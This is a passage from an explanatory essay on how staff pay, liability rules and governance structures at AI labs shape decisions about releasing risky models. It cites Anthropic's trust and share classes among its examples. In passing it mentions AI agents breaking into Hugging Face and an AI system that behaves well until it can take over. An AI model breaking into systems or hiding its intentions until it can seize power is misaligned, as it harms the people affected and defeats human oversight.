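Colleagues can learn something from an evaluator's willingness to lose money by warning them. If an evaluator with shares cared only about money, and her warning would take 10% off the share price, she would speak up only when she put the risk of the shares becoming worthless above 10%. But she would keep quiet about a 5% risk, which her colleagues badly need to hear about. Equity therefore makes warnings more believable partly by making them rarer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether labs more often ignore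 warnings or fail to receive them, which Greenblatt also thought was a key question.

One reply was that none of this should matter, because a company should estimate the risk objectively and then do whatever it had committed to do at that level of risk. On this view, if the outcome depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, the process is already broken. Greenblatt agreed, but he didn't expect labs to have such a process, and he thought it was tricky to choose the right responses in advance.

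Cost is a weak reason to reject the proposal. By one estimate at the time, a mid-level engineer earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity would cost roughly $600 million a year for a thousand such people and $30 million for fifty evaluators. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

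Paying evaluators in cash instead of equity requires deciding who counts as an evaluator, which is harder. Executives usually make the final decision, so paying only a small testing team in cash would leave the most important conflict of interest in place. Some people would prefer that no technical or policy staff held equity. A strict definition of evaluator would also make it awkward for staff to move into or out of the role. Evaluators who switched to cash pay would still have the shares they already owned, unless they sold them.

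A more radical suggestion was to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right, and then give them a huge prize. That would exclude anyone who needs a salary, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction.

No leading lab seems to pay its own evaluators only in cash. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They presumably won't receive its shares, but they may still want the company to invite them back.

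### Pay that staff can't cash in early

Deferral makes people wait longer for their pay or the right to sell their shares. Bhagat and Bolton, who studied bank executives, want executives to hold their shares until some years after they leave office. This answers the objection that staff can sell early. If our researcher couldn't sell $30 million of her shares before a decision, her break-even risk would stay at 4.4% instead of rising to 13.2%.

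However, making an employee wait to sell her shares also means she could lose more money by giving a warning, and it does not address harm to outsiders. If she forfeited the shares by resigning, she would also have a reason to stay and keep quiet. A lab that wanted caution should therefore restrict when she can sell, but let her keep the shares if she leaves.

European Union rules require banks to defer at least 40% of their senior staff's bonuses, usually for four or five years. Anthropic's co-founders must wait only a year to sell most of their shares. Even five years would have been too short at DuPont, which paid most of its fines and settlements 33 years after it decided to keep using PFOA.

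A clawback goes further, because the company takes back pay it has already handed over. The American bank Wells Fargo took back or cancelled tens of millions of dollars of its former chief executive's pay after staff opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. American stock exchanges now require every listed company to recover some executive pay if it has to correct serious errors in its accounts. This rule applies to Anthropic, but a dangerous release wouldn't trigger it. It also exempts shares and options that vest only because an executive stays in the job.

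A lab could adopt a broader clawback that applied, for example, if a regulator found that the lab had broken its own safety rules. No leading lab appears to have announced one. It would help most with catastrophes whose damage the lab could pay for. Even if Anthropic could recover all $232 billion of its employees' equity at full value, the money would cover less than 0.25% of the damage from the $100 trillion pandemic.

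### Bonds and windfall equity

Bebchuk and Spamann's *Regulating Bankers' Pay* (2010) proposed tying bank executives' pay to the value of the bank's bonds as well as its shares, to discourage them from gambling with lenders' money. In our earlier bank example, shareholders would accept a 13% risk of ruin for a $1 gain on $100 of assets. An executive who held the same percentage of the bank's debt as of its shares would accept only about 1%, because she would share in the lenders' losses too.

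Bonds could also make staff more careful at a lab with little debt. A bond pays a fixed amount if the company survives, however well it does, and little or nothing if it collapses. The table shows what happens if our engineer exchanges some of her shares for bonds of the same value, assuming a delay doesn't threaten the company's survival and she is indifferent to risk.

| What she holds | Value after a delay | Value after a successful release | Break-even risk |
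|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | $10 million | $12 million | 16.7% |
| Half shares, half bonds | $10 million | $11 million | 9.1% |
| Bonds | $10 million | $10 million | zero |

The engineer with bonds has more reason than her colleague with cash to avoid a disaster that ruins the company, but no more reason to hurry. So bonds create the incentive that supporters of the argument for caution hoped shares would create. But she would want to hurry if a rival could bankrupt the company during a delay. Her financial losses are also still capped at $10 million, and extinction would be no worse for her than for her colleague.

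After the 2008 crisis, the Swiss bank UBS began paying senior staff part of their bonuses in notes that become worthless if the bank gets into serious trouble. No leading AI lab seems to have copied this arrangement.

Another idea, so far only a suggestion, is "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company, or perhaps anyone, builds AI that safely and massively improves the world. If it paid our engineer the same amount whoever succeeded and whenever they did, she would gain nothing by releasing a dangerous model early or by beating a rival. This is the only one of these pay schemes that deals directly with racing. But someone would have to decide whether AI had gone well, perhaps decades later, and staff who want the money soon may not accept pay on those terms.

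### Making shareholders pay

*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) proposed ending limited liability for harm to outsiders. If a company couldn't pay its victims, each shareholder would owe part of the shortfall in proportion to her stake. To stop owners from escaping by selling, the duty to pay would fall on whoever held the shares when victims filed their claims, or when managers first knew claims were very likely.

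This proposal answers the objection about limited liability, and the evidence from banks and polluting subsidiaries suggests that owners would respond. It works less well when the harm is enormous. Our researcher owns 1/30,000 of her company. If an accident left $1.5 trillion of damage unpaid, she would lose her shares and owe another $50 million. After the $100 trillion pandemic, she would owe more than $3 billion. She has $1 million outside the company, so any bill above that would feel the same to her.

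The wealthiest shareholders could pay more. Amazon and Google own Anthropic shares, so unlimited liability would give them a strong reason to supervise the company closely. But they hold Class N shares, which normally carry no votes (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Unlimited liability might also drive such investors away. In 1992, the law professor Joseph Grundfest objected to Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal on the grounds that shares would end up with people whom courts can't reach.

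California made shareholders liable for their portion of a company's debts until 1931, but limited liability is now standard almost everywhere. Lawmakers have been more willing to expand companies' liability than shareholders'. A new European directive makes companies liable for defects in software, including AI, even if they weren't negligent. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and doesn't change shareholders' limited liability.

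### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts make companies pay punitive damages, on top of the victim's losses, when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been far worse. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, ordinary damages would cover the cost of the break-in. Punitive damages could also reflect the chance that similar agents might have attacked a power grid.

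Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the $100 trillion pandemic, so the expected harm is $100 billion. If the same weakness is a hundred times as likely to cause a small, contained outbreak as the pandemic, a court could charge the company about $1 trillion for that outbreak. The company could pay, and its owners would face roughly the full expected cost of the pandemic before it happened. If the small outbreak were only ten times as likely as the pandemic, the charge would need to be $10 trillion, which is more than the company has.

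A $1.8 trillion company could pay the full charge for extinction risk only if the near miss were at least about 45,000 times as likely as the catastrophe. Weil's proposal therefore suits dangers that usually give some warning. It works badly for an AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over, because there may be no near miss to sue over.

American law would also have to change. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the victim's losses would rarely be constitutional. If a near miss caused $1 billion in losses, punitive damages would usually have to stay below $10 billion. No court or legislature seems to have adopted Weil's rule for AI.

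### Paying before the catastrophe

Ordinary insurance doesn't work for extinction because the insurer would never have to pay. Nate Soares proposes "apocalypse insurance", which a company would pay to everyone it endangers before taking the risk. He compares it to a trade, since there may be a sum you would accept from someone who can make a lot of money by putting your life at risk.

At $10 million per life, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would cost the company $10,000 for each person alive, or $81 trillion. It couldn't afford that, so it wouldn't release the system. At a risk of one in a million, it would owe each person $10, or $81 billion. It would still profit, because an early release is worth an extra $300 billion to its owners. The owners would break even at a risk of about 1 in 270,000, the same as society's threshold in the earlier calculation. No other proposal here brings the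 owners' threshold for extinction risk so close to society's, at least in theory.

Setting the price would be hard. The company would argue that the risk was tiny, and there are no past extinctions to check its estimate against. If officials accepted one in a million when the true risk was one in a thousand, the company would pay a thousandth of what it should. Soares also asks what a company owes to people who might never be born. And a company might want credit for being slightly safer than a rival that would otherwise take its place.

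He doesn't think the world could run such a scheme, and he favours a global shutdown of AI development enforced by governments. No country has adopted anything like the scheme. Anthropic's promise of 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund differs from it because the fund grows with the share price and the company doesn't have to add to the fund when a release is more dangerous.

### Trustees with no shares

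Anthropic has tried to separate control from ownership. The five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust are meant to have no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the trust holds a single Class T share, which has no economic rights but generally lets the trust elect and remove most of the board.

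A trustee, much like our colleague with cash, is free of the conflict of interest but has no financial reason to look hard for danger. A lot therefore depends on what she knows and cares about. In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body.

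The trust has less power than its right to elect a majority suggests. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors directly, and other shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders will probably control that committee, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

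The directors also don't have to be as disinterested as the trustees. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell among the directors the trust elected. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Hastings has 9,410 shares through restricted stock units, worth about $780,000 at the listing price, and that a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. It also describes a proposed $3 million purchase by Liddell, one of the two members of the board's safety and risk committee. These are small sums for very rich men, but a company that wanted its safety committee to have no stake could forbid such purchases.

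The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly and can only change the directors (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Shareholders may also be able to overrule it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who advised on the trust, says that a large enough majority of stockholders could act as a safeguard, and that the required majority would grow over time. The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check the terms. Mowshowitz concludes from the listing documents that the founders and employees can now overrule the trust together. If so, the people with the most equity can overrule the disinterested trustees.

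Employees would do this through Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters but no economic rights. Mowshowitz says those votes depend almost entirely on how many shares each person has pledged to charity. That gives more say to people who have given up private wealth, though they may still want a high share price so that their charity receives more.

### Founders who keep the votes

The seven co-founders jointly control one Class F share, which has no economic rights but carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Public shareholders can't outvote them on those matters, however many shares they buy. This protects the co-founders from investors who might demand a faster release.

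The Class F share carries no economic rights, but its holders each own about $19.9 billion of ordinary stock. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of her stock and keep her say over the Class F vote. In our example, a successful release raises the share price by 20%, which would earn her about $4 billion now and about $80 million after such a gift. Her break-even risk would stay at 16.7% if she considered only the money, but she would have much less to gain by ignoring her conscience.

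The founders' protection from investors also depends on most founders agreeing on how to use the Class F share. If they don't, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. So if the founders split over a safety question that reached a shareholder vote, investors could decide it.

Anthropic's legal form also gives its directors some freedom. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they thought he was the wrong owner, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Directors of a public benefit corporation could consider more than the price. But they have wide leeway in deciding what benefits the public, and under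 Delaware law only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong. OpenAI has the same legal form.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asks who can stop a lab when its mission and commercial interests conflict. OpenAI's directors had the formal power to do so in 2023 and used it, but staff with shares to sell helped defeat them by threatening to leave. Anthropic's trustees could face the same threat even if they controlled every seat on the board. Staff who held bonds or cash instead of shares would have less reason to threaten to leave, so a lab that wants independent directors to be able to stop a release may have to change how it pays its staff.
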